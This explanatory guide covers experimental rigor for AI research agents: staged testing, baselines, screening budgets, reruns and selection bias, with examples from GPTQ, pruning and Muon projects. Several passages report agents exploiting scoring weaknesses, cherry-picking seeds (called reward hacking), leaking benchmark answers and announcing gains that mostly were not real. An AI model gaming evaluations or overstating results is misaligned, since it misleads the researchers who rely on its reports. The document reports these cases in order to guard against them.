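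In one CliffSearch run, two of the researchers' three starting programs failed because of mismatched number formats. The reviewer found the cause in the benchmark logs. A tier 1 run would probably have exposed the mismatch within seconds.

### Reproducing a known result

Before the full benchmark, the agent should also run an existing method through its own program and compare the score with the published one. If the scores don't match, the program or its settings probably differ from those behind the published score, and that difference would distort the new method's score too.

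The Berlin project on power networks shows why this matters. A power grid consists of connection points, called buses, joined by transmission lines. Polynomial equations describe the grid's physics, and each real solution is a state in which the grid can operate. For K₇, a network of seven buses with a line between every pair, the equations have 21 adjustable parameters, one for each line. The researchers wanted parameter values that allow as many operating states as possible. In 2020, Lindberg and colleagues had published a fast way to count these states, but they had used it to study typical networks, not extreme ones.

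The agent rebuilt this method without any existing code. Its counts matched the published ones only after several rounds of corrections to the symmetry conventions, the parameters and the way it counted solutions. The agent then searched for extreme cases by repeatedly making small changes to the best parameters found so far. The search found a network with 192 operating states, while 1.4 million random samples had produced at most 120. Nearby parameters also gave 192, so the result isn't a numerical accident at one point.

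The new count is 1.6 times the old one. If a symmetry mistake had made the agent count every solution twice, an ordinary network with 120 states would have appeared to have 240, more than the real record. The comparison with published counts makes such a mistake very unlikely. Nobody knows the true maximum for K₇, so 192 is only a lower bound.

A reproducible baseline can still be weak. In another Berlin project, the agent worked on Muon, an optimizer (a rule for changing a model's weights at each training step). The agent's version lowered perplexity by about 5% compared with the Muon in the code it had received. That code lacked weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and adding it accounted for about two of the five percentage points. The agent could measure this contribution only because it had tested each change separately.

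### The best improvement possible in principle

It also helps to know the largest improvement possible. For GPTQ, the original 16-bit model gives a good estimate of that limit, because rounding the weights normally makes a model worse. Suppose the original has a perplexity of 6.2 and ordinary GPTQ gives 6.5. A perfect column order could then lower perplexity by about 0.3, or 4.6%. If the agent reported a 5% improvement, its 4-bit model would be better than the original, so it would make sense to look for a bug first.

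The Berlin agent calculated a bound of this type in a project on pruning, which reduces the computation a model needs by setting some of its weights to zero. The researchers had a method for choosing those weights, but it sometimes failed catastrophically. They asked the agent to find out why, then fix or replace the method and outperform existing methods with 60% of the weights removed.

The agent found that the method was mathematically flawed and could not be repaired. While investigating, it noticed that pruning weakened a layer's outputs unevenly. Some rows of the weight matrix lost more than half their output, while others lost less than 10%, so the agent proposed rescaling the remaining weights to restore the balance between rows and columns.

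For comparison, the agent used a least-squares calculation that adjusts the remaining weights to bring the layer's output as close as possible to the original. If P₀ is the perplexity after plain pruning, P_LS the perplexity after least squares and P the perplexity after rescaling, the share of the possible improvement is

(P₀ − P) / (P₀ − P_LS)

Rescaling achieved 92% of the perplexity reduction from least squares. With invented numbers, if pruning gave a perplexity of 20 and least squares reduced it to 15, rescaling would reach 15.4. A more sophisticated method could gain little more, so the agent had no reason to look for one. Least squares minimizes the error in each layer's output rather than perplexity directly, so it is a very strong reference point for perplexity but not a guaranteed limit.

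Across 27 experiments, the rescaling lowered perplexity by 18–50% on models with 125 million to 9 billion parameters. It worked with two pruning methods and three model families, took ten lines of code and added less than 1% to the computing time.

A looser bound is easier to calculate but less useful. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's improvement by the distance between the theoretical best and worst scores, so that results can be compared across 18 research tasks. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, so an improvement from 0.90 to 0.92 counts as 0.02, even if no method could exceed 0.93.

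When nobody can calculate a bound, the best known result is a reasonable substitute. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* by Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each idea got 25 minutes of training, and the agents compared the final losses. The researchers measured the time to reach a target loss only for the best idea. Training with that idea took 19.7 minutes, which was 45% less than the baseline's 35.9 minutes but far more than the 2.1 minutes the best human solution took.

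### When a small run may reject an idea

The three-tier rule seems to contradict itself, because the agent uses tier 2 to look for signal but must never draw conclusions from small runs. This isn't a problem when there are only a few ideas, since the agent can use tier 2 just to catch bugs that tier 1 missed, such as a program that finishes but produces nonsense. But if the agent has a hundred ideas and a budget for thirty, it needs some way to choose among them.

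Suppose that 10 of the 100 ideas are good, a full evaluation takes 8 GPU-hours and a small run takes 0.2. The agent could screen the ideas with small runs and fully evaluate only those that do well. If the screen passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, 8 good and 18 bad ideas get the full evaluation. Those 26 evaluations take 208 GPU-hours, and the 100 small runs take another 20.

| Approach | Full evaluations | GPU-hours | Good ideas found | GPU-hours per good idea |
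|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 100 | 800 | 10 | 80 |
| Screen passes 80% of good ideas, 20% of bad | 26 | 228 | 8 | 28.5 |
| Screen passes 50% of good ideas, 20% of bad | 23 | 204 | 5 | 40.8 |
| Test 25 ideas at random | 25 | 200 | 2.5 on average | 80 |

The worse screen saves only 24 GPU-hours and loses three more good ideas. It is still twice as good as choosing ideas at random for about the same amount of compute. The bad ideas that get through use 144 GPU-hours with either screen, so rejecting more of them is a better way to save compute than accepting a screen that misses good ideas.

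Testing everything finds two more good ideas than the better screen, at an extra cost of 286 GPU-hours each. That may be worthwhile if a good idea will make a very expensive training run cheaper, but probably not if the agent can easily invent another hundred ideas. (The example assumes that the full evaluation always recognizes a good idea, although chance differences between seeds can hide one.)

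Successive halving repeats the screening several times. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses it to choose among candidate programs for running an agent. The system tests all candidates on 30 items and keeps the best 30. It extends the test to 60 items and keeps 15, then to 120 items and keeps 8, and finally picks the winner on 300 items. With 60 initial candidates, this would take 5,040 item evaluations, compared with 18,000 for testing every candidate on all 300 items.

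An evaluation cascade works similarly but uses a threshold. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs through repeated variation and selection, a program moves on to harder tests only if it does well on easier ones. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) screens candidate parts of an optimization program on small problems and promotes only those that rank in the top 20% of everything tested so far. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) estimates that testing everything on a small set and only the top 20% on a larger one takes half the resources of testing everything on the larger set.

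The safety of such a screen depends largely on how the run is made smaller. A random subset of the test questions gives a noisier score but doesn't systematically favor any candidate. For a program that answers half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 60 questions and 6 with 300. If the small run uses a smaller model, the idea may affect that model differently from the full-size one, and adding test questions won't reveal the difference.

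An agent can therefore reasonably discard ideas after a small run if it has many of them, the small run uses the same model and task as the full benchmark, and losing a few good ideas is acceptable. The stricter Berlin rule is better if the small run uses a smaller model, or if the report will state that an idea doesn't work. The report should list an idea that failed only the small run as "not tested in full".

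An idea that does well in screening still needs a full test before it is accepted. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), an agent improves its own software, and each change must pass a screen and then a full validation. The system adopts the change only if all the required runs are complete, their records are valid and the pass rate is higher than the baseline's.

The pass rates of a screen are usually unknown, but an agent can estimate them by testing the screen on ideas whose value is already known. *Cortex* (2026) tested a screen for new coding-agent instructions on 20 placebos and 3 harmful rules, and the screen rejected all 23. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coding agent never opened any of the placebo instructions and the procedure automatically rejects anything unused. The test also included no good instructions, so it couldn't show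 how many of those the screen would wrongly reject. In the example above, an agent could estimate this by putting ten known improvements through the small run, which would take only 2 GPU-hours.

### How small runs mislead in both directions

In the pruning project, several extensions of the rescaling method didn't help on small models but gave 7–11% improvements on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Screening on the small models would have ruled out all of these extensions.

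Optimizers provide the best-documented examples of the opposite error. Language models are usually trained with an optimizer called AdamW, and many papers have claimed that a newer one is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives after careful tuning. The speed-up of the best ones fell from 1.4× on models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× on models with 1.2 billion. Many of the larger claims came from weak baselines. Adjusting only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made one popular AdamW recipe up to twice as fast.

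Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, when the learning rate falls. An agent that stops a long run after a few minutes may therefore pick the wrong optimizer. A short but complete run in tier 2, including the final decrease in learning rate, is safer.

Later work suggests that the advantage doesn't have to shrink. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of each model. Muon and two similar optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a gain of only about 10% for Muon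 with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% when they held the overall size of each weight matrix constant. An agent that reused a small model's settings on a larger one might wrongly conclude that Muon doesn't scale.

Which optimizer does better also depends on whether the agent compares them after the same number of steps or the same amount of time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on diffusion models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but each step took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate levels of loss in less time.

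An early result far larger than the noise can also mislead. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a version of Muon in which weight decay weakens during training. In the first stage, Xin compared it with ordinary weight decay at the same settings. The new version's advantage was 35 times the noise between seeds and equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned both methods, the saving was only 1.03-fold.

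As model size increased from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters (those the model uses for each token), the method's advantage at shared settings fell from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. With tuning, the advantage rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051. Someone with only the untuned results would expect the method to become less useful on larger models, but the tuned results suggest it becomes more useful. The increase is tentative because these models are tiny and the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting.

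Gains on small models may not carry over to a production model, as an Anthropic project found. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 that it reached its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, using models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

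The agents did better in a later project that targeted a large model. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The tasks were different, so this result doesn't explain the earlier failure, but it shows that agents can find methods that work on large models.

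### Choosing a minimum decision scale

The minimum decision scale is the smallest model or problem size from which the agent may draw conclusions. Smaller runs serve only to catch bugs. For the pruning extensions it was probably around 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody knew that before the larger runs. An agent can estimate it in advance from methods that people already understand:

1. Choose two methods whose order at full scale is known, such as a baseline and an established improvement. They should resemble the ideas the agent will test, because two optimizers reveal little about training data.
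2. Run both at several sizes and tune each one separately. Repeat a run with a new seed to measure the noise.
3. Take the smallest size from which the better method always wins by clearly more than the noise.
4. Write that size down before testing new ideas, so that the agent can't choose it to suit a result.
5. Test any winner at one larger size before relying on it.

The third step reflects a condition in *Predictable Scaling* (2026) that the better of two methods must usually stay better when the scale changes. The last step is necessary because small experiments alone can't show that their results carry over to larger ones, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out. Sometimes they carry over very well. The same paper mentions a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

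Tuning is often the hardest part. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that loss follows a predictable curve even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. But the curve appeared only after an extensive search for good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. No curve was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, and the curve was rough with 64 and accurate only with 256.

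Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding one this good, an agent would have to try 37 combinations on the small model and 10 on the larger one. But small runs use much less compute. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the model, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

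Predicting the best settings from smaller models saves some of this work, but the prediction errors can be large relative to the effect under study. Xin extrapolated from the two smallest models to the third and overshot the best setting by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The overshoot worsened the result by up to 0.002 bits per byte, while the advantage being measured was 0.005.

Lowering the learning rate of a small run can also make it more reliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares how different mixtures of training data rank when used to train small and large models. The rank correlation (1 means the same order) was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones.

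Even with good tuning, predictions far beyond the tested model sizes are risky. Lourie and colleagues compared placing a language model's normalization layers before or after each main block. They fitted curves to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million, using about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters. Putting the layers before each block worked better over this range and was easier to tune. The prediction for much larger models depended on an assumption about the lowest loss each design could reach. The curves predicted that this design would stay ahead if the two limits were equal, but that the other would eventually overtake it if the limits could differ. Lourie and colleagues based their choice mainly on the sizes they had tested.

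## Rerunning failures and surprising successes

Even in a run at a sensible scale, a bug, a machine fault or a lucky seed can make an idea look better or worse than it is. A rerun repeats the experiment inside the project to check whether the failure or success is real.

Agents don't reliably rerun failures and surprising successes on their own. Trehan and Chopra found that a single error could lead their agents to simplify a method step by step instead of debugging it. In one project, a mistake in a baseline led the agent to abandon the research idea. The agents also accepted implausibly good results. They described an average error of exactly zero, which came from degenerate output, as a successful test of the hypothesis. In another case, they kept testing a hypothesis even though the baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks.

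### Which results call for a rerun

It is best to write the triggers down before the first experiment, in a form that leaves little to judgment. For the GPTQ project they might look like this:

| Result | Trigger | What to suspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any run that ends without a score | A bug, or a fault in a machine or service |
| Out of memory | Any | A large matrix the program doesn't need |
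| Far worse than a simple baseline | Perplexity higher than with plain rounding | A bug in the new code |
| Better than theory allows | Perplexity below that of the original 16-bit model | Leaked answers or a changed evaluation |
| No movement | Ten experiments without improvement, or identical scores from different settings | A setting that never reaches the program |

Running out of memory is weak evidence against a method. *The Agentic Researcher* tells the agent to clear the GPU's memory between experiments, process a model's layers one at a time, and recompute intermediate values during training instead of storing them. The agent also prints a summary of memory use to find the step responsible. It may report that the method doesn't scale only if all this fails.

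Some failed runs look like successes. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports that two agents spent 65.5 hours trying out the software before the study began and exposed more than a dozen faults in which a success signal referred to the wrong thing. For example, one simulation exited normally after a fatal error in its input. The researchers then made it a rule to judge success by the output itself. In the GPTQ project, that would mean opening the saved model and confirming that the weights sharing a scale take no more than sixteen different values.

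When a search stops improving, it may have run out of good ideas, or its changes may no longer be reaching the program. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an agent that ran 40 short training experiments overnight. It kept 9 changes and discarded 28, and 3 runs crashed. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, so the author read the logs and found that a linter (a tool that checks and tidies code) had been lowering one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after each save. The agent missed this because it checked only the version history, where the value was still 0.5.

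The author lost about four hours of compute and plans to add a three-line check before each run that the file hasn't changed. The ideas the agent discarded during those hours deserve another run too, because it tested them with a learning rate it hadn't chosen.

### The order of diagnosis

Once a result has met a trigger, the agent can usually find the cause fastest in this order:

1. *Read the log.* This costs almost nothing and often settles the matter.
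2. *Run the same code with the same seed.* If the problem returns, the agent can study it. If it disappears, the cause is probably outside the program, such as a network failure or another job on the same GPU.
3. *Shrink the case* for as long as the problem persists, for example from a whole model to one layer. Each further attempt then takes seconds.
4. *Change one thing*, chosen so that two possible explanations predict different results.
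5. *Fix the cause*, and leave everything else as it was.
6. *Run the original experiment again* at full size with the original seed. The small case may have contained only part of the problem.
7. *Repeat with new seeds*, for the baseline as well as the new method.

New seeds come last because an agent that changes the seed and the code together can't tell whether it fixed a bug or got a lucky seed.

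The log includes whatever the agent wrote. Ganesan describes four incidents in which agents exploited a weakness in the scoring. In two, the agents had stated the exploit in their own reports before the operator found it in the scores. An agent may also leave its results unread. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, checked the records of 119 agent runs to see how the agents handled evidence. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments but reached a lasting verdict on only 30. For the other 32, it either never read the results or later withdrew its verdict.

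A correct fix can make the result look worse. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), agents developed a computer player for the strategy game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. Their simulated test agreed with live games only because two errors canceled out: the late-game opponents were too strong, and the simulation overstated how fast the player's own side grew. Correcting just one error would have spoiled the agreement, and an agent that judged each fix by the score alone might have undone the correction. With both errors corrected, the player came first in 43–49% of simulated games.

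### The GPTQ bug that nearly hid a good method

The quantization project from Berlin shows what an agent can lose by skipping the diagnosis. The scale parameters determine which sixteen values a 4-bit weight can take. If a whole row of weights shares one scale, those values must cover the row's largest weight, which leaves wide gaps between them. Group quantization gives each group of neighboring weights in the row its own scale. This takes a little more storage but allows smaller gaps where the weights are small.

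The agent added group quantization to GPTQ and got a perplexity of 437 on a Llama model, which is as bad as guessing evenly among 437 tokens. Without further investigation, this result could easily have been recorded as evidence that group quantization doesn't work on Llama.

The agent investigated instead and found that its program calculated the scale parameters in advance from the initial weights. By the time the program reached a later group, GPTQ's corrections had changed the weights in that group, so the scale no longer fit them.

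For example, suppose the weights in a group initially lie between −0.7 and 0.8. Sixteen values spaced 0.1 apart cover that range, so GPTQ's rounding moves no weight by more than 0.05. Then the corrections from earlier columns push the largest weight up to 1.3. The highest available value is still 0.8, so the error is 0.5, ten times the normal maximum. GPTQ passes this error on to later weights, which can push them out of their ranges too. If the program recalculates the scale for the range from −0.7 to 1.3, the spacing grows to 0.133, but the largest error is only 0.067.

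The fix was to calculate the scales from the updated weights. Perplexity fell from 437 to 9.22, and *The Agentic Researcher* describes the repaired variant as the best result. It names the cause and the two scores but not the individual steps of the diagnosis, which could have gone like this:

- Make the group as wide as the whole row. There is now only one scale, which ordinary GPTQ also calculates at the start, so the result should match ordinary GPTQ. It does, even with the bug, so the fault appears only when there are several groups.
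- Quantize one small layer with two groups. The first group comes out right, because nothing has changed its weights before GPTQ reaches it. The second doesn't.
- Print the second group's scale next to its current weights. Some of the weights lie outside the range that the scale covers.

The agent's formula tests didn't cover the scales. Even a test of the whole program could have missed the bug on matrices that small, because a matrix with 64 or 128 columns has only one group at a common group size of 128 columns.

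### A "collapse" and a leak

A bug made the method in the GPTQ project look bad, but faults can also look like discoveries. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and shared their code and data. Agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time. If a program counts each refused request as a wrong answer, the score drops sharply as soon as the limit takes effect, which looks like a sudden loss of ability.

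Rerunning that experiment at a quieter time might have eliminated the collapse. A better safeguard is to record the number of valid responses next to every score. If 960 out of 1,000 requests failed, the agent should repeat them before it calculates anything.

In the same experiment, the agents founded their own journal. Its editor, also an agent, warned of gaps between code and claims in three submissions. A hundred seconds later, another agent audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

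Running the same program again would have given 91.7% again, because the leak was part of the program. The agent should therefore rerun a suspicious success with the suspected advantage removed. If the source of the advantage is unknown, the agent can shuffle the correct answers among the test questions. A legitimate method will then score no better than guessing, but a program that reads the answers will still score well.

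The Hearthstone project had a less obvious leak. The player looked ahead by trying out moves on copies of the current game, which seemed to raise its rate of first places by 23.6 percentage points. But the copies included the state of the random number generator, so the player saw how random events would turn out in the real game. *Build, Don't Play* reports that the gain disappeared when each copy got a new seed. The difference was then −0.65 points, with an uncertainty of 1.14.

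Most of the gains that agents announce seem not to be real. Shi and colleagues compared claimed improvements with the logged results and found that only 16–29% were real. Their method relies on an AI model to extract the claims, although software checks every quotation against the record. The exact percentages may not apply to other tasks, but they are low enough to justify routinely checking reported gains.

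### The bias from rerunning only failures

An agent that investigates only its failures will make its results look better than they are. Suppose it tests 200 useless methods, and bugs make 20 of them look worse and another 20 look better. The agent will fix the first kind of bug and leave the second. The errors roughly canceled out on average before the debugging, but all the remaining ones favor the new methods.

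Random variation has the same effect even without bugs. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing the success test in one run, and the agent reruns it until it passes, the chance of a pass rises to 14% within three attempts and 40% within ten.

An AI research agent should follow criteria set in advance for when to rerun an experiment, covering both surprisingly good and surprisingly bad results. It should limit the number of retries and log every attempt. The agent should discard a run only if it finds a fault in it. It should count all other runs and, if there are several, report their average rather than the best score.

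The experiments in *ScientistOne* followed this kind of policy. If a run crashed because of an infrastructure problem, such as a timeout or a rate limit, the researchers restarted it from scratch, up to a limit of three attempts in total. They never repeated a run to improve its score. Of the 75 runs, 16 needed at least one retry, and all 75 eventually produced code and a paper.

Infrastructure failures can be hard to identify. The researchers also retried runs in which the paper failed to compile, which may be the research system's own mistake. Retrying such runs makes a system look slightly more reliable than it is. An agent should diagnose a memory failure before classifying it as an infrastructure failure. Otherwise, a method that needs too much memory would get repeated chances to succeed on inputs that happen to fit.

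The log is most useful if it records what the researcher knew when deciding to restart. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of the errors AI models make when grading agents, lists every departure from its original plan with the date and the results its researchers had seen by then. They restarted one run after timeouts, before they had any data from it. After an outage of Claude Opus 5.5, they restricted an analysis to the three judges with complete data. At that point they had not read the verdicts for that analysis, but they knew the results from another benchmark. Readers can therefore see that neither decision was a reaction to a disappointing score on the same data.

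Rerunning only strange-looking results would miss errors like the canceling ones in the Hearthstone simulation, which produced an ordinary result. So it makes sense to also rerun a few unremarkable experiments chosen at random.

### The best of forty variants

A good score can be misleading even if the program has no bugs and the agent ran each variant only once, because reporting the best of many variants selects for luck as well as quality.

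Suppose that 40 variants have no effect and their scores differ only by random noise with a standard deviation σ. The chance that all 40 score below a given value is the chance that one does, raised to the 40th power. A single variant scores at least 2σ above average about 2.3% of the time. With 40 variants, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977⁴⁰, or about 60%. The table shows how far ahead the best variant is on average if the noise follows a normal distribution.

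| Useless variants tried | Average lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 40 | 2.2σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |

If the seed changes perplexity by about 0.5%, the best of 40 useless variants will seem about 1.1% better than the average. The gain would often pass a standard significance test run on that variant alone, because the test doesn't correct for the other 39.

When some variants do work, the winner's score usually reflects both real improvement and luck. If the true effects are centered on zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the fraction of an observed gain that is real is on average τ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ equals σ, the best of 40 variants seems about 3.1σ better than average, but on average only half of that lead is real.

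The winner therefore needs to be tested on seeds that weren't used to choose it. In the Hearthstone project, the best of many saved versions of the player gained 1.2–2.1 points on the seeds used to select it but was 0.7 points worse on unseen seeds. *Build, Don't Play* gives this as the reason for an extra check before a new version replaces the old one.

If the method and the baseline each get k fresh seeds, the noise in the difference between their averages is σ√(2/k). That is about 0.8σ with three seeds each and 0.5σ with eight, so three seeds are enough to confirm a gain of 3σ but not one of σ. The agent can save compute by giving fresh seeds only to the top few variants. But if it then uses the new scores to pick the best of these, it has made another selection, and the reported score should come from another set of fresh seeds.

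Shi and colleagues consider it reward hacking, or manipulating the evaluation instead of solving the task, when an agent chooses a seed because it scores well. They say the same of an agent that picks its final candidate by taking the best of several scores on part of a test set and never confirms it on the whole set.

### More than forty experiments on Muon

The Berlin project on the Muon optimizer is a real search of about this size. The agent ran more than 40 experiments in a session of over twenty hours, each training a 124-million-parameter Llama-type model for 10,000 steps. Its best version achieved a 5% gain over the Muon it had been given and lowered perplexity by about 8% compared with AdamW.

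The agent's two changes were to add the missing weight decay and a normalization step. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients and, before each update, transforms it to act about equally strongly in every direction. It approximates this transformation with a fixed number of repeated calculations. The agent found that rescaling the average before these calculations gives a better update for the same number of them.

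Changing one thing per experiment separates the two gains, but it has a blind spot. Two changes may each help alone but solve the same problem, so that using both brings nothing extra. The agent checked this with a 2×2 test, which covers every combination of the two changes:

| Reduction in perplexity | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalization | 0% (baseline) | about 2% |
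| With normalization | about 3% | about 5% |

The gains almost exactly add up, so the two changes seem to work independently. If the bottom right cell had been 3%, weight decay would have added nothing on top of normalization. The design also uses the runs efficiently, since all four cells contribute to the estimate of each change. But with three seeds per cell, the noise is about 0.6σ in each estimated gain and 1.2σ in the test for additivity, which compares 5% with 3% + 2%.

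Selecting the best of 40 variants is unlikely to explain the 5% gain. If all 40 were useless, the noise between seeds would have to be about 2.3% of perplexity for the best one to look that good. The gain also held across random seeds and a wider range of settings, although *The Agentic Researcher* gives neither the number of seeds nor the spread between them. Three other research groups have independently proposed normalization steps for Muon, which makes a real effect more plausible but the agent's idea less original. The agent tested only one model design and one dataset, so the gain may not carry over to others.

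A variant that needed no extra memory reached about 4.8%. Without knowing how much results vary between seeds, we can't tell whether the remaining 0.2 points are real. The variant without extra memory is the sensible choice unless runs with new seeds show a clear difference.

### When to stop debugging

The Berlin rule treats a crash as a bug, never as a sign of a bad idea. This works well for crashes, particularly since agents tend to overestimate how long a repair will take. *The Agentic Researcher* notes that they often drop an approach as too slow to implement when writing the code would take less than a minute. But most research ideas run correctly and don't help, and an agent that applied the rule to those as well could keep working on them indefinitely.

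The best reason to give up on a method is a mathematical one, as with the flawed method in the pruning project. In the quantization project, 9 of the 24 experiments had negative results. Many of these methods were meant to exploit correlations between rounding errors, which GPTQ's corrections already minimize. Knowing why a method failed also helps the agent avoid similar ideas.

Agents often stop without explaining why an idea failed. Shi and colleagues measured how often agents responded to evidence against an idea by either repairing it or naming a cause. Saying only that it "did not work" didn't count. On tasks that involved improving a language model after its initial training, the average rate was between 43% and 67%, depending on the model, though some of these averages come from only a few runs.

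If no explanation turns up, it is reasonable to give up on a method after all of the following:

- The formulas agree with a reference computation, and the program reproduces the baseline when the agent switches off the new part.
- The method helps on an artificial case built to suit it. If it fails even there, the code or the idea behind it is probably wrong.
- The agent has tuned the method as carefully as the baseline.
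- The full evaluation, repeated with several seeds, rules out any gain large enough to matter.

Agents are particularly bad at the last of these. According to Maier, 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results in the 936-agent experiment treated a non-significant difference as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a method lowers perplexity by 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6% to 1.0%, so the experiment hasn't ruled out a worthwhile gain of, say, 0.8%. Four times as many seeds would halve the standard error. If the average stayed the same, the interval would then end at 0.6%, and the agent would have good reason to drop the method.

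If a project runs out of budget before it meets these conditions, the agent should record the method as unresolved, along with the last symptom and the explanations it has already excluded. The Berlin project on the optimization program Boscia produced such a result. On one problem with 150 yes-or-no variables, the agent's new rule caused a 26-fold overhead. The agent traced this to a bottleneck in the code that better data structures could relieve, which is a reason to rewrite that code before judging the rule on such problems.

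## Testing on several model families

A result can survive every rerun and still hold only for the model on which the agent measured it. In the quantization project from Berlin, the agent compared column orders on models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Yi. *The Agentic Researcher* gives figures for three of the models, all at 4 bits:

| Model | Reduction in perplexity from a better column order |
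|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% |

The best-known alternative to GPTQ's usual order is act-order, introduced in March 2023. It starts with the columns that have the largest diagonal entries in H, which correspond to the strongest inputs. Rounding errors in these columns affect the output most, so it helps to round them while many other columns can still be adjusted to compensate.

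The example with two weights of 0.4 shows why the rounding order might matter for one model and not for another. GPTQ can still use only whole-number weights, but the inputs are now x and 10x, so the correct output is 0.4x + 4x = 4.4x. If GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, it adds only 0.04 to the second, which then rounds from 0.44 to 0, and the whole output is lost. If it starts with the second weight, it adds 4 to the first, which then rounds from 4.4 to 4, and the output is off by only 0.4x. With equal inputs, both orders give the same result. A model with a few very strong inputs may therefore gain a lot from a better order, and a model with more even inputs almost nothing. This is a plausible reason for the spread, but *The Agentic Researcher* doesn't identify the cause.

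Seeing the spread required testing more than one model. An agent that tested only Qwen would have reported a solid gain of 20%, and running more seeds would only have made that figure more precise.

An average would hide the spread too. The mean of the three reductions is 31%, which is far from the reduction for any of the models. Using the geometric mean of the perplexity ratios instead gives a reduction of 41%. Neither number helps someone who wants to quantize a fourth model.

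The table doesn't isolate the effect of the family, because the Qwen model is also much smaller than the other two. To separate family from size, the agent would need models of similar size from each family, or two sizes from each. Some orders that accounted for the size of the rounding error beat act-order in certain cases, such as on some models at 3 bits, but none of the seven was best in every case.

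### A good method or a broken baseline

If a better order cuts perplexity by 74%, the baseline's perplexity was nearly four times as high (1/0.26). The agent's best result on Llama was 9.22, after it fixed the group quantization bug. If that figure is for the same model and precision, the baseline's perplexity was at least 35. GPTQ in its usual order barely worked on this model, so the 74% partly reflects how badly the baseline failed. Anyone who would otherwise have used the usual order gets the full improvement, but nobody should expect a similar gain over a 4-bit model that already works well.

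A few cheap runs would help to explain a gain this large:

- *Plain rounding.* If it beats the baseline, GPTQ's adjustments are doing harm.
- *Someone else's GPTQ program.* If it scores much better with the same order and settings, the fault is in the agent's program.
- *Several random orders.* If most of them do about as well as the new order, the usual order is unusually bad for this model and the new one isn't special.

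A baseline can also look bad because the scoring program misses its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four released 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Many public scoring programs look for the final answer inside a mathematical formatting box. The original models often wrote "the correct answer is B" in plain text, while the trained models more often put the B in a box. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 percentage points with the public programs but 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored by a program that accepted both forms, so 82% of the reported gain came from the change in format.

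On a pair of models with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format. So the measurement error can vary from model to model, and a comparison across families may partly reflect how well the scoring program parses each model's outputs. Rescoring the stored outputs with a second program takes no GPU time.

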